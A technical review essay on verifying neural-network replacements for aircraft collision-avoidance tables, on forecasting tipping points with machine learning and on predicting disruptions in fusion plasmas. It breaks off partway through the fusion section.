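However, a low squared error does not ensure that the right advisory gets the highest score. Suppose the table gives −10 for a left turn and −11 for a right turn. A network that outputs −10.8 and −10.2 recommends the wrong turn, while one that outputs −9.2 and −11.8 recommends the right one, though both are off by 0.8 on each score. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the penalty when the network underestimates the score of the best advisory or overestimates that of any other. The factor for the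 best advisory is four times as large because there are four others. The network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories with ordinary squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss.

The resulting network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2% of states. It was also fifty times slower than looking up a score, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time.

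The small networks at first did worse than the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against the table's 1.47, in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to a jump in the scores. The table penalises "clear of conflict" if an alert is in progress and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet on straight paths. At the edge of that region the score drops by 15 points or more. The networks blurred the edge and also became less accurate elsewhere. The penalty follows from a short formula, so the researchers removed it from the training data and added it back to the network's output, which reduced the rate to 1.56. The system also adjusts its scores in flight. When the researchers included some of these adjustments in working out which advisory the network should prefer, the rate fell to 1.45.

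That is about the same as the table's rate, but the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

### How a score error moves the switching line

Let x be the intruder's distance to the right of the aircraft's nose, in thousands of feet, and suppose the scores for turning left and right are

Q_L = −5 + 0.5x, Q_R = −5 − 0.5x

The two lines cross at x = 0, so the aircraft turns away from the intruder, whichever side it is on. Suppose the network underestimates Q_L by 0.9 and overestimates Q_R by 0.9. The large network's typical error was about this size, though the slopes here are invented. The lines now cross where −5.9 + 0.5x = −4.1 − 0.5x, at x = 1.8. If the intruder is 1,000 feet to the right, the aircraft turns right, towards it.

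In general, the switching line moves by the difference between the two scores' errors divided by the difference between their slopes, so it moves furthest where the scores cross at a shallow angle.

Choosing the wrong advisory near the line can greatly increase risk, even though the two advisories have nearly equal scores there. In the example, turning the wrong way at x = 1 lowers the score by only 1 point. But if the optimisation deducted 1,000 points for a near-collision, 1 point would correspond to a risk of 0.1%, almost seven times the table's average rate in the simulations. The scores also assume that every later advisory is the best one. In a head-on encounter, left and right may score almost the same because either works if the aircraft keeps to it. A system that makes a small error every second can lose much more than 1 point.

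Some switching lines matter much less. When the intruder is far away, it makes little difference whether the aircraft starts with a weak left turn or a strong one. The 2% disagreement figure weights all these states equally, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the errors are.

### What Reluplex proved

A simulation tests a finite number of encounters, but *Reluplex*, a program by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), checks a network's output for every input in a region. It searches for an input that violates a stated property, and if there is none, the property holds throughout the region.

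This is possible because a ReLU network is linear once we know which of its units are active, meaning that their input is positive. Take the network

y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

and the property that y is never below 1. If both units are active, x lies between 0 and 1 and y is exactly 1. If only the first is active, y = x with x at least 1. If only the second is active, y = 1 − x with x at most 0. The units can't both be inactive, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. The property therefore holds for every number x, although we checked only four cases.

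Each network in the ACAS Xu prototype has 300 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts with the linear equations between layers and lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these violations one at a time with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. The program splits a unit into its two cases only if the unit needs repair five times. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the remaining units often had only one possible case left.

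Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved for 42 networks that the output is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the intruder is directly ahead. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Their program confirmed this property for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. For one network, it found an input with large vertical separation where the advisory differed from the table's. It also found that 35 networks violated another property, but the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable. They caution that the program rounds its calculations, so its results aren't fully rigorous.

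Proofs of this kind are open-loop, meaning they cover a single output of the network and leave out the aircraft's motion. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead, and the network outputs a strong left turn for one second, a strong right turn for the next, and so on. Its output is never "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property. But the aircraft's heading only swings between 0 and 3 degrees. After 20 seconds at 500 feet per second, the aircraft has flown 10,000 feet forward and moved only about 260 feet to the side, which is still a near-collision if the intruder comes head-on. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left for future work a proof that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart.

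### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022) address this closed-loop question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their method changes the system slightly by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. This makes the number of possible inputs finite, so a computer can run the network on every one, regardless of the network's size or design.

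The search starts from collisions and works backward. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and angles to 1.5 degrees, the unsafe states fall into 1,267,200 groups. For each group and each turn command, the computer calculates exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, keeps the ones where the networks would have issued that command, and goes back another second. If no earlier states remain, the rounded system can't reach that group. If the search gets back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

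Bak and Tran then replay this path without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, the researchers make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends either by showing that the rounded system is safe or by finding a real collision in the original system.

The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys each advisory immediately and exactly. Even so, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision when the aircraft followed the original networks' advisories. In one case, a slow aircraft met a fast intruder, and turning as soon as the intruder came into range was already too late. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the networks' advisory turned the aircraft back into it.

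A third collision came at the end of a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advisory switched from a weak left to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input a strong candidate for the cause. Representing the angle by its cosine and sine would remove the jump, as it does for networks that estimate orientation.

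They also proved, in about 32 minutes, that the rounded system is safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the aircraft could collide even with the original, unrounded networks.

Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each under the same ideal conditions. A batch averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were approaching each other vertically, so most batches contained no collisions of the second kind. In all the simulated vertical-approach collisions, the aircraft flew at 343 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search found one at 964.

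Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so we don't know which of these collisions the original table would have avoided. The table may also fail to prevent a collision when the aircraft is too slow to escape.

### Proofs without a time limit

Most closed-loop methods calculate forwards, enclosing all the states the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. As *Vancomycert* (2026) points out, the approximation errors compound, so these methods can give guarantees only for a limited time.

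Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid this by choosing a better property to check. One of their examples is a car that follows another. Let p be the gap between them, v the speed at which it closes, and B the strongest braking. The car can still avoid a crash if

p > v²/(2B)

At v = 20 m/s and B = 5 m/s², the car needs a gap of more than 40 m to stop in time. If the controller acts once a second, coasting until the next decision uses another 20 m, so the car may coast only if the gap is more than 60 m and must otherwise brake. If the car starts with enough room and every command obeys such rules, it still has enough room at the next decision, and therefore at every later one. The remaining step is to prove that the network obeys the rules in every state with enough room. This is an open-loop check, but together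 with the proof about the motion it guarantees safety for an unlimited time.

The rules contain terms such as v², which standard network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues enclose these terms between straight-line pieces, pass the simplified problems to an existing verifier, and check any violation it reports against the exact formula. If the violation is real, they can calculate the whole region of inputs around it where the network fails.

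They applied this to networks for vertical advisories, with six layers of 45 units, and used safety rules for aircraft that other researchers had already proved. The intruder flies level, and the study ignores "clear of conflict" advisories. Teuber and colleagues found the following results for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe input regions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
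| Do not climb | Safe | none | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Safe | none | 0.28 hours |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | Unsafe | 5,259 to 49,428 each | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

In one unsafe case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switched the advisory to a descent at the same rate, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. The two proofs also assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these advisories as well. An engineer could use the lists of unsafe regions to retrain the networks or decide where a backup controller should take over.

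### Research prototypes and the standard for unmanned aircraft

None of these networks is the system in the official ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, which the American standards body RTCA (2020) published in December 2020. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) the same month. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, DO-386 is the current version, and the ACAS Xu algorithm has a vertical and a horizontal module and relies on optimised lookup tables.

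The collisions that Bak and Tran found therefore involve networks that imitate an early prototype, and are not evidence of how safe the standard's tables are. The vertical networks that Teuber and colleagues tested are also a research system. TCAS, the system that airliners must carry today, does not use a neural network.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The prototype has remained a standard test for verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) used the same 45 networks and ten properties, which make 186 problems. Programs had 116 seconds for each problem, whereas the original checks took between seconds and days. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs of three of the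 properties for every network they apply to. One of these properties limits the score of "clear of conflict", and Reluplex had run out of time on it for four networks. Like the competition results, these proofs are still open-loop.

Closed-loop verifiers work with controllers about the size of these advisory networks. The test problems in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include a car's cruise control with five layers of 20 units, and the largest controller it describes has layers of 100, 100 and 20 units. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified were the vertical-advisory networks, with 270 units each. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but they check only a tiny neighbourhood of one input.

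Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, use a different method for spacecraft. They approximate the outcome of a manoeuvre by a polynomial in the starting state, divide the range of starting states until the polynomials are accurate enough, and then bound each polynomial. They apply this to an approach to another spacecraft and a transfer from Earth to Mars. The method requires a smooth controller, so it couldn't be used unchanged for advisories that change abruptly.

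*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct a network's errors, which a verifier only finds. The method runs the network on every state in the original table and stores the correct advisory in a second, smaller table wherever the network gets it wrong. In use, the system checks the second table first and runs the network only if the state isn't there, so it agrees with the original table in every state that the original table contains.

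The more advisories the network gets wrong, the more memory the exceptions need. If exceptions make up 3% of the entries and each takes as much space as before, the system can be at most about 33 times smaller than the table. On two simplified open-source systems, the best networks were right for at least 97% of the data. The network and exceptions together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

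The guarantee covers only the states in the table. Between those states, the network can still switch advisories in the wrong place unless the system rounds every measurement to the nearest listed state. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions of states, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude. Neither version shows that the original table keeps aircraft apart. Size is also a problem. The complete ACAS Xa and Xu standards cover up to 10,000 times as many states as the two simplified systems, and Christensen and colleagues note that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of working memory.

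## Forecasting a collapse that is not in the data

Someone forecasting whether a lake, a power grid or an ocean current will collapse usually has records only from before the collapse, whereas the engineers who compressed the aircraft advisories had a table of answers to copy. The fold, dx/dt = r + x − x³, shows what such records contain and omit.

The system starts in its upper resting state, and r slowly falls. That state is 1 at r = 0 and 0.88 at r = −0.2. A straight line through these two points gives 0.76 at r = −0.4. But the upper state vanishes at r = −0.385, and at r = −0.4 the system rests near −1.16. More measurements and a more flexible curve don't help much, because the upper state changes smoothly and stays above 0.577 up to the threshold.

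### Slow recovery as a warning

The speed of recovery from a small push is more informative. The slope of r + x − x³ with respect to x is 1 − 3x², so a small displacement from the resting state shrinks like e^(−kt), where k = 3x² − 1.

| r | Resting state | Recovery rate k | Time for a push to shrink to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.7 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
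| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 12 |

As the system approaches the threshold, k falls to zero. Researchers call this decline critical slowing down, and it is a useful warning because they can measure it while the system is still safe. Near a fold, k shrinks like the square root of the remaining distance, so k² falls roughly in a straight line. k² is 4 at r = 0 and 1.74 at r = −0.2, and a line through these points reaches zero at r = −0.35. This is a fairly good forecast of the threshold, made from the same two settings that gave such a poor forecast of the state.

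This works only if the forecaster knows that a fold is coming. At several other common bifurcations k itself falls linearly, and a forecaster who assumed a linear fall here would put the threshold at −0.59, far too late.

### Is variance enough?

We can't push an ocean current to see how fast it recovers, but random disturbances push it all the time. Noise of strength σ makes the state fluctuate around its resting value with a variance of about σ²/(2k). In the example, this variance is 2.3 times its r = 0 value at r = −0.3, and more than ten times that value at r = −0.38. Successive measurements also become more alike, because each disturbance takes longer to fade. Both changes are the classical early-warning signals.

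Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, proposes a test that needs only the variance. The method, TIPMOC, takes 100 samples at each of up to 50 successive values of a condition u. It fits a straight line to the variances, and also the curve

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

which rises without limit at the threshold u_c. In theory, γ is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for the other bifurcations that Masuda considers. If the curve fits clearly better than the line at three values of u in a row, the method raises an alarm and gives its estimate of u_c.

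In simulations of seven set-ups that approach a bifurcation, the alarm came in time in 93% to 100% of runs. In two models that never tip, there were no false alarms in 100 runs of each. One of them is a random process whose variance grows steadily. A test based only on a rising trend would have raised a false alarm for this process, because the trend was even more consistent than in the systems that tip.

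The estimates of the threshold were much less reliable. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of them met Masuda's standard for accuracy, an error of at most a tenth of the distance from the starting value to the threshold. When the alarm came early, the estimated threshold tended to be too close. Masuda didn't apply the method to real data, noting that there is little experimental evidence that variance diverges near tipping points.

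Better curve fitting can't distinguish a fall in k from a rise in the noise σ, because the variance σ²/(2k) doubles if k halves or if σ rises by 41%. In Masuda's false-alarm test, the variance grew in a straight line, which is the alternative that the method compares with its curve. Noise that grew at an increasing rate would be harder to tell from an approaching threshold.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, tried a more difficult comparison. They simulated six systems in two ways. In one, the system drifted towards a threshold and noise began to push it back and forth between two basins, which is called flickering. In the other, the system did not drift, but the noise grew stronger and then weaker. In most of the six systems, a score based on variance distinguished the two cases no better than chance. A network trained on 4,000 simpler simulated series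 did much better in all six. It also found flickering in three real records, two of the body temperature of dormice before hibernation and one of the drying of southern Ethiopia thousands of years ago, but missed it in two other dormouse records.

Variance alone can therefore be enough to detect a threshold if the noise stays steady or grows linearly, but not if the noise changes in an unknown way.

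### Slow drift, fast change and noise

So far r has drifted slowly towards the threshold, but a system can also tip while r is far from it. With r fixed at −0.2, the divide between the basins is at 0.21. If a run of random disturbances pushes the system from its upper resting state at 0.88 down past this point, it falls to the lower resting state. The recovery rate stays at 1.32 until the jump, so no trend precedes it.

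Noise can also cause the jump earlier than drift alone would. At r = −0.38, the divide is only 0.11 below the resting state. With σ = 0.1, the variance formula gives a typical fluctuation of 0.16, so the system will probably have jumped before r reaches that value.

Fast change needs a slightly different example. Let

dx/dt = (x − s) − (x − s)³

where s is a condition that moves the resting states along with it. At every fixed s, the system can rest at s + 1 with a recovery rate of 2. If s rises at speed v, the distance y = x − s obeys dy/dt = −v + y − y³. This is the fold again, with −v in place of r. At v = 0.3 the system lags a little behind its moving resting state. At v = 0.4 it can't keep up, and if the movement lasts long enough, it falls into the other basin. Nothing in the records from before the movement points to this, because the recovery rate was 2 throughout.

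*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three types of tipping and notes that classical signals may fail when fast change or noise causes the tipping. These signals measure a slowdown that only slow drift reliably produces.

### A transformer trained on simulated transitions

Sevinchan and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on about a million simulated examples to estimate how close a system is to a threshold. In each example, a small system approaches one of three bifurcations and drives up to 14 other variables, which are randomly connected and subject to noise. The three are the fold, the Hopf bifurcation (where a steady state gives way to oscillation) and the transcritical bifurcation (where two resting states exchange stability).

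The network, TipPFN, reads at most 128 time steps and outputs the remaining distance to the threshold, from 1 (far away) to 0. It can also read records of the same system in which the distance is known, which lets it adapt to a new system without further training.

To compare methods, Sevinchan and colleagues used the probability that a record heading for a transition gets a higher risk score than one that isn't. A score of 0.5 is chance. Averaged over groups of test systems, their results were:

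| Test systems | TipPFN, no extra records | TipPFN, two extra records | Variance trend | Earlier classifier (Bury, 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three like the training data | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Five other models with slow drift | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Four models with fast change | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Three based on real systems | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All fifteen | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

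TipPFN was the best method overall, but most of its lead depended on the extra records. Without them, it was barely better than the earlier classifier on unfamiliar systems with slow drift, and no better than chance on fast change. In a model of the Atlantic circulation under fast change, it scored 0.26, so it ranked the safe record as riskier in about three out of four pairs. Two extra records raised the score to 0.91. However, these records may include a transition, as in one of the paper's worked examples, and then the network no longer has to forecast a kind of collapse it has never seen in that system.

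Extra records didn't always help TipPFN. On recordings of brain activity before epileptic seizures, its score was 0.67 with no extra records, 0.36 with one and 0.82 with two. On a noisy laboratory experiment, its score stayed near 0.52 however many extra records it had, slightly below the variance trend's 0.57. The variance trend also beat TipPFN on a harvesting model (0.91 against 0.85) and on the Atlantic model with slow drift (0.93 against 0.85) when TipPFN had no extra records.

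Two features of the comparison may have favoured TipPFN. The earlier classifiers need at least 500 time steps, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch or pad the short records for them. The variance trend is also a weaker test than Masuda's, which can use up to 5,000 samples and checks for a particular curve. The low variance scores therefore don't contradict Masuda's results.

Sevinchan and colleagues also ran TipPFN without extra records on six real time series. It signalled trouble in a power grid two minutes before the failure became visible, and its estimate of when a cyanobacteria population would collapse was off by about a week. Because the grid record ends in a known failure, it can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a healthy grid.

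### Why one basin does not determine another

An early-warning signal doesn't describe what happens after the collapse. For that, one needs a model that can simulate the system in its new state, and data from the old state may not be enough to build one. Compare two systems:

dx/dt = x − x³ and dx/dt = x − |x|³

The two systems are identical for positive x. A run that starts at a positive x stays positive and settles at 1 in both, so no amount of data from such runs can distinguish them. For negative x, the first system settles at −1, while the state of the second falls without limit. Both rules are smooth at zero, so a preference for smooth functions doesn't help choose between them either.

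Göring, Hess and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024). If a kind of model can represent any smooth system, it includes infinitely many models that fit the data from one basin perfectly and are wrong in another. They tested three widely used kinds of model on a Duffing oscillator set up to have two resting states, training each kind 50 times on four runs from one basin. The models fitted that basin well but failed in the other, and more data from the same basin didn't help. When trained on data from both basins, they learned the whole system.

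Göring and colleagues also took 20 networks that had learned both basins and continued training them on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the basin used for training hardly changed. So training can move a network away from the right model, as well as fail to find it, when the data cover only one basin. Networks with the usual small starting weights also begin with a single resting state, which biases them towards systems with one basin.

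Knowing the form of the equation removes the ambiguity. If the rate is known to be a combination of 1, x, x² and x³, data from positive x determine the four coefficients, and the resulting equation correctly predicts the resting state at −1. Göring and colleagues prove that with the right list of terms, a single run is usually enough to identify the equation. The method fails if the list lacks the cubic term, and nobody knows the right list for a brain or a climate.

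### Carrying a model to new settings

Crossing a threshold also involves a new setting, such as a lower r. Some methods train one network on records from several settings and learn a number l for each record, with the network's weights varying linearly with l. They predict behavior in a new setting by extrapolating l, but this often fails across a threshold.

*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Göring's study, traces part of the failure to how l enters the network. In the fold, changing r shifts the rate by the same amount at every x and does not change its slope, 1 − 3x². If one number controls all the network's weights, the slopes wrongly change along with the offsets, and this error may be small within the training range but grows beyond it. Trede and colleagues therefore use two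 numbers, one for the weights that affect slopes and another for those that don't. They also penalise networks in which the setting affects many weights, since in most physical equations it affects only a few terms.

The split was tested on the Selkov system, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, using training data only from settings where the reaction comes to rest. The best models with two separate numbers correctly predicted where oscillation begins and where the reaction comes to rest again. Giving the network two numbers that both acted on all weights didn't have the same effect. The penalty alone was enough for the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, where networks trained on steady settings extrapolated correctly to chaotic ones.

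These improvements depend on assumptions about the equation, mainly that the setting enters it in a simple way and affects few terms. These assumptions are much weaker than a full list of terms, but Göring and colleagues' result still applies, because the new models can extrapolate only if the assumptions rule out many of the alternatives that would fit the same data.

### Reservoir computing with the setting as an input

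If one knows the setting, one can simply give it to the network. Kong, Fan and colleagues did this in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse* (2020) with a reservoir computer. This is a network with fixed random internal connections, in which only the output weights learn. Its internal state h changes according to

h(t+1) = (1 − α)h(t) + α·tanh(W·h(t) + W_in·x(t) + w_p·(p + p₀))

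where x is the measured state of the system, p is the setting, and α controls how quickly h changes. The prediction of the next state is W_out·h(t+1). The matrices W and W_in and the vector w_p stay as they were drawn, so training reduces to fitting W_out by linear regression, which takes seconds.

The engineer trains the network on records from a few safe values of p, say three, then raises p past the largest of them and checks whether the system collapses in a rollout. *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024) reports that such a network also reproduces the behaviour of coupled oscillators close to the transition.

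*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) compares reservoirs with transformers on four systems. The first is a food chain of three species, in which the predator dies out when the resource becomes too plentiful. The second is an electrical power system whose voltage collapses when demand is too high. Most of its constants come from Kong and colleagues' paper. The other two are the Ikeda map, which describes light in a laser cavity, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes flame fronts and other irregular patterns.

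Unlike the fold, these collapses involve no resting state whose recovery could slow down, because the system moves chaotically within an attractor before the threshold. At the threshold, the attractor meets the edge of its basin and the state can escape. Just past the threshold, the system behaves as before for a while and then suddenly collapses.

For each system, Zhai and colleagues trained 50 networks of each kind on three safe settings and ran each network from 20 starting points. They then raised the setting until the predicted system collapsed or they reached the end of the search range.

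| System | True threshold | Reservoir: runs with a collapse, mean threshold | Transformer: runs with a collapse, mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 100%, 0.99986 | 38%, 1.14958 |
| Power system | 2.98983 | 100%, 2.98983 | 0.1%, 3.02578 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 100%, 1.0073 | 0% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 200.04 | 94%, 200.163 | 30%, 200.332 |

The difference is large, especially since Zhai and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for the transformers and counted a collapse anywhere in that range. In the food chain, the largest training value was 0.99, so the transformers placed the threshold about 16 times too far beyond the data. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is a partial exception, because when a transformer did predict a collapse there, its threshold was only about 14% too far from the last training value. Zhai and colleagues write that the transformers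 never predicted a collapse, which conflicts with their table unless they mean the test settings just past the threshold.

Training on 21 to 31 settings instead of three didn't help, nor did using transformers with 0.67 million to 15 million weights or adding an adjustable offset for the setting, like p₀ in the reservoir. Two large pretrained forecasting models, PANDA and Chronos-2, also failed on the food chain. PANDA, trained on more than 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, predicted several oscillations accurately, but its long predictions were unreliable and tended to drift towards a constant state.

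Zhai and colleagues suggest that reservoirs succeed because they are dynamical systems themselves, while a transformer is a fixed function of the last 512 time steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because a transformer that reads its own outputs is also a dynamical system, whose state is those 512 steps. Differences in tuning may also matter, since an automatic search adjusted each reservoir to its system, including how strongly the setting acts on the reservoir, whereas the transformers had the same configuration for three of the systems. The transformers' errors at the safe settings were also 4 to 13 times larger, which could matter a great deal in the power system, where the threshold is only 0.00005 above the last training value.

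Zhai and colleagues' results don't conflict with TipPFN's, because the two models had different tasks. TipPFN, which was trained on many simulated transitions, only has to estimate the distance to a threshold. The transformer had to simulate a particular system at a setting where the system behaves in a new way.

The reservoirs' success also requires knowing the setting in each record and the value to test, and the threshold must be fairly close to the training values. In the first three systems, the threshold was beyond the last training value by about half the width of the training range. In the fourth, it was a full width beyond, and the success rate fell to 94%.

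Zhai and colleagues point out that a reservoir can't predict the exact time of the collapse or the state after it, since the training data contain no information about that state. The fold shows why escape is easier to predict than the final state. At r = −0.4 and x = 0.58, the rate is −0.015, so x keeps falling past the former resting state. A model can learn this from data on the upper side, if it also extrapolates the effect of r correctly. To predict that the fall ends at −1.16, it would need information about negative x. In the chaotic systems, the state moves over a wide region even at safe settings, which probably gives a network more to learn from than a record of a system at rest.

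### False behaviour in step-by-step models

A learned model can also show transitions that the real system doesn't have. The Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, has two concentrations, u and v:

du/dt = a + u²v − (b + 1)u, dv/dt = bu − u²v

*Initializing LSTM internal states via manifold learning* (2021) notes that at a = 1 and b = 2.1, the Brusselator's only attractor is a closed loop around which the concentrations circulate. *Pathologies of Neural Networks As Models of Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes a network that predicts the Brusselator one time step at a time. The network's predictions sometimes settle on a few points of the loop and repeat exactly, for example every 13 steps.

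Suppose that 13 steps take the real system once round the loop and 0.001 of a turn further. Measured as a fraction of the time for one turn, this overshoot is the same from every starting point, because every point takes equally long to return. The predicted states should therefore spread over the whole loop after many turns. But a network's errors differ slightly from place to place. If their total over 13 steps varies from −0.002 to 0.002 of a turn, depending on the starting point, it cancels the overshoot at some points. Some of those points attract nearby states, so the predictions settle there. An error of less than 0.0002 of a turn per step can be enough to cause this.

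A step-by-step network can also send two different states to the same next state. The Brusselator's equations never do this, since each state has only one past. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) maps the regions where this happens in a network trained on the Brusselator. The training data came from Euler's method, which takes a straight step along the current rate of change, so the fault may come partly from that approximation.

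A network can make larger errors at parameter values it wasn't trained on. In the system dx/dt = −px, one step of length τ multiplies x by e^(−pτ). If a network's weights depend linearly on p and fit the data at small p, the network multiplies x by about 1 − pτ instead. At pτ = 0.1 the two factors are 0.905 and 0.9. At pτ = 2.5 they are 0.08 and −1.5, so the real system decays to zero while the prediction changes sign at every step and grows. Trede and colleagues prove that splitting the learned number doesn't remove this error, and they give a formula for how far such a model can extrapolate before the error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

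The 2021 work on pathologies recommends training networks to learn the rate of change instead of the next state. Reversible networks, which give every state exactly one past, solve only the problem of merging states and can still show false bifurcations. Learning the rate introduces an error if training relies on a crude numerical method. For dx/dt = −x and steps of 0.5, each step multiplies x by 0.607. A network that fits this with Euler's method learns a rate of (0.607 − 1)/0.5 = −0.79 instead of −1. More data doesn't correct this error, but shorter steps or a more accurate numerical method reduce it.

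## Holding a fusion plasma short of disruption

Fusion researchers have records of many collapses, which forecasters of lakes and ocean currents usually lack. Their most common machine, the tokamak, is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Coils produce part of the field, and an electric current through the plasma produces the rest. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its heat and then its current. *A procedure for rule extraction from a Self-Organising plasma disruption predictor* lists the possible damage, including local overheating, excessive stress on the walls and harm to superconducting magnets.

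Each run of the machine, called a shot, typically lasts seconds. *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (Zhu, Rea and colleagues, 2020) used about 7,100 shots from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and 996 of them ended in unintended disruptions.

### Why the best operating states are near the limit

Magnetic field lines wind around the ring, and the safety factor q is the number of times a line goes round the long way for each time it goes round the short way. Where q = 2, a line closes on itself after two long turns and one short one. The plasma has some electrical resistance, so field lines there can break and reconnect into separate loops called islands, through which heat escapes. This process is called a tearing instability. An island may stop growing, or it may stop rotating with the plasma, lock to the wall and lead to a disruption.

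Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, take the fusion gain, the power produced per unit of heating power, to be proportional to

β_N / q₉₅²

where β_N is a scaled measure of plasma pressure and q₉₅ is the safety factor near the edge. Lowering q₉₅ from 4 to 3 at the same pressure raises this gain by 78%. But high pressure and low q₉₅ both make tearing more likely, and so does slow rotation. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction, needs all three for its standard plan of producing ten times its heating power for more than 300 seconds.

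A small step towards higher performance can make disruptions much more likely. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a campaign at the European tokamak JET in which raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

### How far a disruption resembles a fold

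Tearing can have a threshold and hysteresis, as a fold does. A much simplified equation for the width w of an island, with pressure P, is

dw/dt = −1 + Pw/(1 + w²), for w > 0

The −1 represents the field's tendency to heal. The other term is a pressure-dependent drive that acts only once an island exists. At P = 2.5, the rate is zero at w = 0.5 and w = 2. An island narrower than 0.5 closes, while a wider one grows to 2. Lowering P slightly doesn't close the grown island, because the torn state vanishes only when P falls below 2.

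In this model, however, the healthy state never vanishes. Its basin shrinks as P rises, and at P = 5 an island 0.21 wide is enough to start a tear. A large enough disturbance therefore tips the plasma into tearing. The smallest islands still close about as fast as they did at lower P, so slow recovery, the usual early sign of a fold, may give little warning.

Real plasmas differ from the fold in further ways. Some islands grow from nothing, without a threshold. The stability limit depends on how temperature, density, rotation and current vary across the plasma, and it moves during a shot. Lowering the pressure can sometimes cause tearing too. In a disruption the current dies out and a new shot has to begin, so there is no other resting state from which an operator could slowly bring the plasma back.

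According to *A control oriented strategy of disruption prediction to avoid the configuration collapse*, no model built from physical principles can predict when disruptions occur, even without a time limit. Researchers therefore train neural networks on past shots.

### A controller trained on predicted risk

Seo and colleagues began with a network that predicts tearing. They used magnetic measurements to label each phase of past DIII-D shots as 0 (stable) or 1 (tearing). The network uses the state of the plasma and the planned commands to predict what β_N and a risk score T will be 25 milliseconds later. T, which they call "tearability", lies between 0 and 1.

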